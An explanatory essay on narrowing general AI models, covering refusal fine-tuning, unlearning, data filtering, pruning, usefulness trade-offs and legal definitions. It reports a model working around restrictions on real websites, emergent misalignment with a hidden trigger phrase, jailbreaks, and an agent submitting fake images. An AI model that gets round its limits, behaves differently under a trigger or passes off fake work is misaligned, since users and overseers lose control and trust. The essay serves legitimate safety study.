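Giving a general model a specific task does not confine it to the actions its operator intended. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

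### Fine-tuning a model to refuse

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A company can use it to teach a model to answer requests on one subject and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this with several alternatives on small open models. In one trial, they trained a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to accept maths problems and program-execution tasks and to refuse six other kinds of request, such as summarising articles and continuing stories. They then tested it on those six kinds and on others absent from its training.

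| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Off-topic requests refused (kinds seen in training) | Off-topic requests refused (new kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request it covered, but the model answered about half of the new kinds. When the researchers reversed the trial, asking the model to accept the six language tasks and refuse maths and programs, fine-tuning did even worse. The fine-tuned model refused 28 per cent of the new kinds, compared with 42 per cent for the instruction alone, though results varied a lot between tasks, so that gap may not be reliable. More variety in the refused examples generally helped,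 perhaps because a model that has only refused maths learns to refuse maths instead of to stick to its job.

The probe is a small classifier that filters requests based on the model's internal activity, without changing the model itself.

Circuit breakers change the model more deeply. Let r(x) be the network's internal activity on request x before training, and r′(x) its activity afterwards. For a permitted request a and an off-topic request b, training reduces

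α‖r(a) − r′(a)‖² + β max(0, cos(r(b), r′(b)))

The first term keeps the network's activity on permitted requests close to its original activity. In the second term, a cosine of 1 means the activity on an off-topic request points in the same direction as before, and 0 means the direction is unrelated. Training pushes the cosine towards 0, which disrupts the process that would have produced an answer. The numbers α and β balance the two aims.

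Yunis and colleagues also found that fine-tuning almost only changed how the network processed the last part of a request, whereas circuit breakers changed the processing throughout the request. The researchers think this may explain why circuit breakers held up better against prompts designed to defeat them. But circuit breakers were much harder to set up, and small changes in training settings could change the results a lot.

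### Narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning a model for one job can also change how it behaves outside that job. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models only on medical instructions. All four then answered harmful questions more often, though nothing in the experiment was meant to weaken their refusals. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 18 per cent of one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) before the medical training and 60 per cent after it.

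Training a model on one narrow, bad task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called "emergent misalignment". In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. When they then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

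The control conditions help explain the result. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not become misaligned when the user in the training data had asked for it for a computer-security class. The change seems to depend on the apparent intent behind the answer. In a further experiment, the training data contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model was misaligned only when the prompt contained that phrase, so ordinary tests could have missed the problem.

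Later work suggests that the narrow and broad changes are hard to separate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in partly overlapping directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. The misalignment was uneven, though, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

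Emergent misalignment depends on the model being general. A program that could only write code would have learned to write bad code, but it could not have expressed views about humanity. A company that specialises a general model should therefore test it on tasks far outside its job.

### Why unlearned abilities come back

Developers usually use unlearning to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses. Sasaki and colleagues instead chose what to keep and tried to remove everything else, which comes closer than most methods to making a general model narrow.

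Their method has two parts. The model generates a wide variety of text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards pure chance, so that every possible next word becomes about equally likely. At the same time, ordinary training on medical instructions preserves its medical ability. If L_f measures how much the model still predicts on its own text and L_r measures its errors on the medical instructions, training reduces

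λL_f + (1 − λ)L_r

where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. When the finished model's predictions on a request are close to chance, a separate check returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

For a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo 2, the results were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 51% | 48% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (one of two sets) | 29% | 0.3% |
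| School maths problems solved | 71% | 0.4% |
| Easy science questions answered correctly (guessing gives 25%) | 76% | 48% |

The model became much narrower and lost little of its medical ability. It also kept some of its ability in science, partly because the network represents questions about health and biology much as it represents medical ones. The boundary of "medicine" is therefore blurred inside the network, as it is in ordinary language.

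But the narrowing did not last. When Sasaki and colleagues trained one of their models further on only 400 examples of ordinary instructions, the success rate of attacks rose to about 40 per cent. They concluded that the harmful abilities had been suppressed but not fully erased.

The likely reason is that training tends to make the smallest change to the weights that meets its target. To stop a model from answering questions about a subject, training can either remove what the network knows about it or interfere with how that knowledge reaches the output. Interference takes a much smaller change and does less damage to other abilities, which often share the same parts of the network. The knowledge therefore stays in the network, and restoring access to it takes far less work than teaching it again.

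In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for this explanation. They used circuit breakers to suppress some of a model's knowledge of biology, then trained it further on general text unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned. General text could not have taught the model those specialised facts, so they must still have been in the network. Models that had never learned the facts did not gain them from the same training.

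The speed of recovery also suggests that unlearning leaves some knowledge in place. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared models that had unlearned medicine with models whose training data had the medical words hidden. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed only a thirteenth as much retraining as the filtered one to reach normal performance on medical text, even though it was worse at predicting that text before retraining. A poor score immediately after unlearning is therefore a bad guide to how much knowledge is left.

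### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Filtering a model's pretraining data should leave no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested the method by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter removed every document containing several terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A gentler version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

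The researchers measured the models' knowledge with public questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question had four possible answers, and always picking the longest would have scored 46 per cent. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess, and also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general subjects showed no apparent loss.

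The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

The most important limit is that filtered models can still use the missing facts when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read, reason and apply what they read.

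Giving a filtered model a web search tool may therefore undo much of the benefit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the same tool could look up the information directly, so the model might add little. Circuit breakers made it harder for a model to use text supplied to it, and worked well together with filtering. But none of the defences held when the model was both retrained and given such text.

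Filtering also works much better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed rude and hateful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a model can be offensive without special knowledge, but to explain a laboratory technique it needs precise facts that come from a small share of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

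The loss-of-control argument is mostly about abilities such as planning, persuasion and deception, which are harder to filter out of training data than a specific topic. A developer can leave out papers on virology, but planning appears in recipes, football reports and instructions for assembling furniture. Removing every example would leave very little to train on. Filtering is therefore a plausible way to reduce particular kinds of misuse, but it is much less promising for making a general model incapable of escape.

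### How long does ignorance last?

Recent experiments have made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Deleting a whole document because it mentions a disease wastes the rest of it, so they hid only the medical words. In an article about growing vegetables in water, for instance, they could hide a sentence about salmonella and keep the text about farming. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

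For the largest model, hiding words was far more effective than deleting documents. An unfiltered model could match its performance on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power when words were hidden, and about one-thirtieth when documents were deleted. With words hidden, the model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost only a little performance in biology.

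A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Developers still have to train such a model to refuse, which turned out to be easier than expected. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, while still answering ordinary questions.

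Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medicine throughout training. They removed the most medical documents, then used some of them every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting medical text well. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

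| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Hiding medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1 billion, with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in the model's original training.

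These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests measure different things. A model can probably learn to predict medical papers fairly well by picking up their vocabulary and style, while answering specialised questions requires knowing particular facts. A developer who says a safeguard is durable therefore has to state which ability it protects against.

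The evidence from specialised biological models is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of data exclusion that Evo 2's developers used. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

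The exclusion was selective but uneven, and it was easy to reverse. Most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100, if suitable data were available.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their 10,000 steps do not take much computing. They expect the main obstacle to be data, since the creators of the benchmark they used reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That obstacle would be much smaller for a subject with good public data. A company that keeps its weights private faces less risk, because outsiders cannot retrain the model unless the company lets them.

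### Cutting out a smaller specialist

A developer can try to extract a wanted ability from a large network instead of removing an unwanted one. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one's outputs, as Waymo does for its cars. Drexler's proposal for making specialists has a similar aim.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed in *On the creation of narrow AI* that training a small network on the narrow task alone can fail. They gave networks strings of 64 binary digits. The networks had to learn which 16 digits mattered and say whether those digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Some networks trained only on this task, while others also trained on four easier tasks, each of which used a different four of the 16 digits.

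None of the 40 networks with narrow training had learned the task after 2 billion examples. With broad training, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples.

The easier tasks help because the hard one can be built from them. Let p₁ to p₄ be the answers to the four easy tasks, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The answer to the hard task is then

P = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing. Each of the four small tasks involves only four digits, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways. Once a network has learned those tasks, it only has to combine their answers.

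Michaud and colleagues stress that they designed this puzzle to have such a structure, and that many real tasks may not have it. They note that self-driving cars do not need to be trained on a broad collection of text, though EMMA's results suggest that such training can help.

Extracting a skill from a broad network poses a different problem, because skills overlap. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then pruned them to keep only one. A little retraining could often bring back part of the unwanted skill. How much survived depended on each network's random starting values. The researchers got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted puzzles with a penalty for using more neurons. They then could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

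They also tried more realistic tasks. Pruning a larger network took fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to produce a small network that recognised handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning also worked best when they specialised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in Python code. Deleting parts of that model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, once the model was trained further. If Python had its own region of the network, choosing what to delete should have mattered much more.

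Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models on anything outside their specialities, so the experiments show that pruning can shrink a model while keeping it good at one job, but not that pruning makes the model narrow.

It is also unclear how narrow a capable language model could be. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should be able to transfer only the ones they want. Or its abilities may come from a single method it applies to everything, which could make it very hard to build a specialist as strong as a general model.

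Sasaki and colleagues' work suggests that at least basic language ability is shared. When they trained a network from random weights on their specialist data alone, it never learned to produce proper language and scored close to zero. A medical assistant has to understand a patient who mentions her job, her children and a holiday while describing a rash, so it will probably keep some ability to deal with those subjects.

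## How much usefulness does restriction cost?

Restricting a system's breadth usually makes it less useful, because breadth helps with most work that involves people. A medical assistant, for example, is more useful if it can follow a patient's remarks about her job and her holiday. The loss is small for routine jobs with clear rules, where a specialised model can match a general one for far less money. It is much larger for varied work, and for jobs so uncommon that nobody would build a separate system for them. If restriction makes a product much worse, some users will switch to an unrestricted one, which may increase total harm.

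### Why breadth pays

Skills learned on one task often help with another. Waymo's experimental driving model, for instance, predicted paths more accurately when its training started from a general vision-language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues for small models but also presents evidence that large general models have outperformed them on a wide range of language tasks, including small models trained from scratch for the specific task. One hypothesis is that a large network has room for a "semantic hub", which represents an idea in the same way whatever language or medium it arrives in. The network could then use what it learned from English text when a user writes in Spanish.

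Restriction can also make a system less useful in unusual cases. Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy's AI assistant when to take her next insulin dose, because she has flown across eight time zones and the airline lost the bag with her medicine in it. The answer depends on pharmacology, time zones, lost luggage and what she can buy at an airport. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models on real cases from online medical communities and found that 35 to 48 per cent of the errors came from failing to fit medical knowledge to the particular patient. Missing facts were a smaller problem.

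The third reason is development cost. Suppose a company wants to automate 50 kinds of office task (the figures here are invented). Building and testing a specialised system costs $40,000 per task, or $2 million in total. Adapting a rented general model costs $4,000 per task, or $200,000 in total. The difference matters most for small tasks. If automating one of them saves $5,000 a year, the specialised system takes eight years to pay for itself, and the adapted model takes less than ten months. If only specialised systems were available, the company would probably leave that task to its staff. Some of the usefulness lost to restriction is therefore hard to see, because it would have come from systems that are never built.

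### Specialists and generalists in medicine

Medicine has the most direct comparisons, and they disagree. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general models with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

| Test | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
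|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Open-ended medical conversations | 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on a third test, which used questions doctors had asked in practice. The clinical products did about as well on it as the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

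Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Gemini and Claude won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources.

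In each study, the doctors' questions came from the same kind of tool that performed better. Vishwanath's came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng's came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools, and each tool's makers presumably tune it for the questions it gets. This can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a public test, though its margin on accuracy fell to 14 points.

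Both studies have weaknesses. Only 12 doctors, all from one institution, graded the answers for Vishwanath and colleagues. A reviewer of their first draft wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that fundamental flaws undermined its conclusions. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the sample, and Spichak (2026) notes that the researchers released sample questions but not the full set. OpenEvidence ran the survey in the other study, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Doctors who didn't already use OpenEvidence also preferred it, but by a smaller margin. Neither study measured what happened to patients.

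Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, and they add that general models could serve the same purpose. Their result is good evidence that specialising a product can make it more useful. But a product can specialise in its sources and instructions while still using a general model, so the result is weak evidence that removing a model's abilities doesn't reduce its usefulness.

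*LiveMedBench* compares models instead of finished products. The best general model tested, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2 per cent, and the best model built for medicine, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6 per cent. But Baichuan M3 beat some well-known general models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3 per cent. GPT-5.2's lead may be slightly inflated, because another OpenAI model graded the answers. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when judging medical answers, strongly favoured its own.

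### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems still perform much better than general models at some tasks whose outputs are not ordinary language, such as predicting a protein's shape or choosing a chess move. A general model can use a specialised system as a tool, so an organisation often doesn't have to choose between them.

Specialist and general models are more closely matched on medical images. Google's MedGemma is a family of small medical models adapted from its general Gemma models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, and that its 4-billion-parameter version cost a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma lost only a little ability on general tests, so it is not a very narrow specialist. Other medical image models have done worse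 outside their training. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that specialists did poorly on rare kinds of scan, and that a little extra training often changed which type of model did better.

A specialized model can outperform general models on one task and fall behind them on another in the same field. *PsychiatryBench* tested language models on a range of psychiatric tasks. MedGemma, a medical model, was better than nearly all the general models at assigning a case to a specific disorder. But it scored 82 per cent on writing management plans and 88 per cent on series of linked questions, while leading general models reached about 96 per cent on tasks of this kind. Naming a disorder means choosing from a fixed list, but writing a plan requires considering the patient's other illnesses, her family and whether she is likely to attend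 appointments.

Specialist models also have an advantage on tasks that depend on local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters that sorts patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. It did better than a general model 70 times its size and a large medical language model. Knowing how a diabetes drug works doesn't help much in deciding which department handles repeat prescriptions. The researchers note that the comparison was lopsided because they had trained the small model on the hospital's data but not the other two.

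### The case for small specialised models

Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA think many companies are paying for general abilities they don't use. An AI agent makes many calls to a language model, most of them for simple, repetitive tasks such as extracting a date from an email or filling in a form that another program will read. A model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can often do these tasks. By their estimate, running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. The smaller model may also be more reliable at these tasks, since developers can train it to produce only one exact format.

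They propose converting an existing agent in stages:

1. Record the agent's calls to its general model, and remove private information.
2. Group the calls to find tasks that come up repeatedly.
3. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
4. Send those tasks to the small models, keep the general model for the rest, and repeat as new data comes in.

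The savings could be large even if the general model still handles a fifth of the calls. Suppose a call costs 20 cents with the general model and 1 cent with a small one, and small models handle 80 per cent of the calls. The average cost falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 cents. If the general model has to redo 5 per cent of the small models' answers because they are unusable, the average rises only to 5.6 cents.

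Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that central services may cancel some of this advantage. A large provider can keep its computers busy with thousands of customers' requests, whereas a company's own specialised model may sit idle. At 90 per cent idle time, each request costs ten times as much as at full use. They also concede that industry habit and existing investment favour large models.

The most capable general models are expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top score on a widely used set of tests. Simple tasks, such as extracting a date from an email, don't need such a model.

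This argument is about cost, and it supports restriction less than it may seem to. A small model can still be general, and the proposed system still calls a general model for difficult tasks. Companies would use general models less often but would still need them.

### What broad systems now deliver

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best available measure of how much varied work a single system can do. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had done the work for pay, in 23 categories including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would accept its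 work as at least as good.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic published the November result when it released Fable 5.2. The July figure comes from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology press article that also explains some of the improvement. The testers had added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls cut Fable 5's test short after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed all the rest.

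A high score doesn't always make an agent worth using. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, its 16.1 per cent success rate would have meant a cost of about $930 per success, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. With the same spending and a 41.3 per cent success rate, each success would cost about $360. Someone also has to check which projects succeeded. In the July tests, AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, and in one 3D-modelling project GPT-5.5 submitted images that evaluators could identify as fake only by opening the 3D model.

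The index also leaves out physical work, projects that need discussion with the client, and work whose results take time to appear. That may be why Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a less favourable verdict. Her employer, the research group Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

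The index includes no specialised systems, so it can't show that they would have done worse. A dedicated program might well beat Fable 5.2 at designing logos. But matching its range would take dozens of such programs, and few companies would develop one for a kind of project that sells for $200.

Broad systems can do mathematics at the highest level of difficulty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in "New Math from OpenAI" that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, but nobody had to build a new program for each problem. In December, Google DeepMind announced that a team of agents had proved one case of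 the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The agents ran on a version of Gemini 4, the company's general-purpose model.

These results show that broad systems are extremely valuable, but it is less clear that they needed to be broad. Nobody has published a comparison with an equally large model trained only on mathematics and science, which is roughly what Hubinger's STEM AI would be. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a restricted system, because its problems are stated precisely, a computer can often check the answer, and writing a proof requires no access to money or equipment.

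### "We may lose surprisingly little"

Aguirre wants to keep AI from being autonomous, general and superhuman all at once, and thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" usefulness by doing so. In the Keep The Future Human chapter on what to build instead, he argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow anyway. He also argues that the world already has millions of talented scientists who could achieve far more with better tools, so physics, for example, doesn't need an artificial physicist.

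Aguirre does not claim that narrow systems could do everything, and he would also allow general systems of roughly human ability and highly capable systems that only answer questions, subject to his proposed caps on computing power. A product like OpenEvidence would be unaffected in principle. A mathematician could still ask a model for a proof and check it, unless training the model had exceeded the caps.

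The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with Aguirre's claim. The best agents it tested are general and work without supervision for up to 24 hours. They still fail most projects, so they are not yet superhuman at this work, but each improvement brings them closer to the combination he wants to prohibit. His restriction may therefore sacrifice little usefulness today but more every year, which makes his claim hard to judge from current products.

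He does admit one large drawback: cures for diseases would take longer. He answers that waiting is reversible and a catastrophe is not, so almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. The exceptions are the people who die during the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that general superhuman AI would save 10 million lives a year and that restriction delays it by five years, so that 50 million lives are lost. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, waiting saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 50 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.6 percentage points.

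Many people who worry about loss of control would consider that an easy condition to meet. But meeting it requires the wait to make AI safer. If other developers carry on, or if researchers learn little in those five years, the delay could lead to deaths without reducing the danger.

### Do tools lose to agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern argued that competition would make this kind of restraint unstable, and gave two reasons to expect that systems that act will displace those that only advise.

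The first is economic. People want results more than advice, and a person who approves each step slows everything down. By Amdahl's law, the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If human review takes a share h of the original time and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of k, the process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for the analysis and one for a person's review. If AI does the analysis 100 times faster, the report takes about 65 minutes. A competitor that skips the review finishes in a little over five minutes. The first company could keep up by paying for twelve reviewers. But the reviewers may even make the results worse once the AI is much better than they are. Gwern gives the example of chess matches in which people played with computer help. At first the humans improved on the computer's choices, but by about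 2007 they increasingly lost games because of their own mistakes.

Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and which experiment to try next. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds that tools trained on people's routine decisions have large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so those mistakes never appear in the data. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

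A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that even a tool might recommend being used as an agent. If someone asks it for the most efficient plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool carry it out, since the tool is the most capable resource its owner has.

Critics reply that choosing training examples, though a kind of action, is very different from spending money or sending emails, so a developer can have much of the benefit for intelligence without giving the finished system any power over the world. They add that a system can do more than advise without having unlimited autonomy. Trading programs buy and sell without human approval, but well-run firms limit what they can trade and how much. Drexler thinks narrow services will win on economic grounds despite the advantages of agency. The claim that an agent never does worse also leaves out what customers will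 pay for assurance, since a hospital may prefer a system that is unable to change prescriptions to one that has only learned not to change them.

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. The major AI companies now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of superintelligence, says the companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores also came from systems that open files, run software and correct their own work.

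Gwern's prediction about intelligence has had a more mixed record. Language models acquired most of their early ability by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of passive training he expected to fall behind. He has since remarked on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after such training, which suggests that the distinction between tools and agents was never very sharp. Tools also remain in use where someone has to take legal responsibility for a decision. For example, doctors send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day but still write the prescriptions themselves.

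### When users switch to an unrestricted system

If restricted systems are less useful, some people will stop using them. A simple model shows when this makes restriction counterproductive. Let H_general be the average harm per user when everyone uses an ordinary general system, with its usual safeguards. A restricted system reduces this to H_narrow. But a share s of users move to an unrestricted alternative, such as a model whose safeguards somebody has removed, where the average harm is H_unrestricted. Restriction reduces total harm only if

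(1 − s) × H_narrow + s × H_unrestricted < H_general

When H_narrow is lower than H_general and H_unrestricted is higher, restriction stops helping once s reaches

(H_general − H_narrow) / (H_unrestricted − H_narrow)

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H_general | 10 | 10 |
| H_narrow | 2 | 6 |
| H_unrestricted | 12 | 30 |
| Total if 30% of users switch | 5.0 | 13.2 |
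| Share of switchers at which restriction stops helping | 80% | 17% |

In the first example, restriction removes most of the harm and the alternative is only slightly worse than the general system, so total harm falls by half even though nearly a third of users leave. In the second, the same number of users leave, but restriction removes less of the harm and the alternative is much more dangerous, so total harm rises by 32 per cent.

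Judging by the comparisons in medicine, s could vary widely. If doctors prefer the specialised product, as they did in Feng and colleagues' study, few have a reason to leave it. If a company limits its staff to a tool that fails at half their tasks, many of them will probably open a general chatbot on their phones.

Averages can be misleading here because the people who switch are not a random sample. Suppose 1 per cent of users are malicious and cause 9 of the 10 units of harm in the first example. If all of them switch and the alternative makes them 20 per cent more harmful, they alone cause 10.8 units. Restriction then fails with s at only 1 per cent, although according to the table it could tolerate 80 per cent. For deliberate misuse, whether a dangerous alternative exists matters much more than how many ordinary users like the restricted product.

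The model also assumes that harm increases with the number of users. That is reasonable for fraud or bad medical advice, but a single system that escapes human control could do enormous damage even if few people use it. The model counts only harm, so a system that is safe because it is useless would score well.

Developers can keep most of a system's usefulness by removing only the abilities that few people need, which gives ordinary users little reason to switch. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for biological threats did not appear to reduce performance on general subjects. Anthropic's Fable 5 hands requests on certain restricted topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, found that this happened on 2 per cent of the tasks in a test of knowledge work, and Anthropic says it happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Some users are affected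 more than others, however. A restriction that an accountant may never notice might interrupt a virologist's work on a vaccine every day.

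## Where could law draw the line between narrow and general?

Users can switch from a restricted product to an unrestricted one only if a developer offers one. A law can bind every developer in a country, but officials and courts need a workable way to tell narrow systems from general ones. They could look at what the seller says the product is for, what the model can do, or how much computing power went into it.

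A general chatbot sold as a medical adviser is a hard case for all of these tests. Suppose a company rents a general language model, instructs it to discuss only health, and sells it to the public as Dr Chat. The product looks narrow, but the underlying model can also write software and draft contracts.

### By purpose: what the seller intends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws the line by purpose. US law defines a product as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, so nobody has to measure how general the product is. If Dr Chat's maker advertises that it can tell whether a mole is cancerous, Dr Chat is a device, and the company needs the FDA's authorisation for that use. The company would need a further authorisation to advertise it for heart disease as well.

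AI developers update their products often, and a full application for every update would be slow. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a skin-cancer program might plan to retrain it every six months and release a new version only if it catches at least as many cancers as the old one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new application.

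Dr Chat's maker would struggle to write such a plan because it doesn't control the model. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the answer to every medical question may change.

### When the seller makes no medical claim

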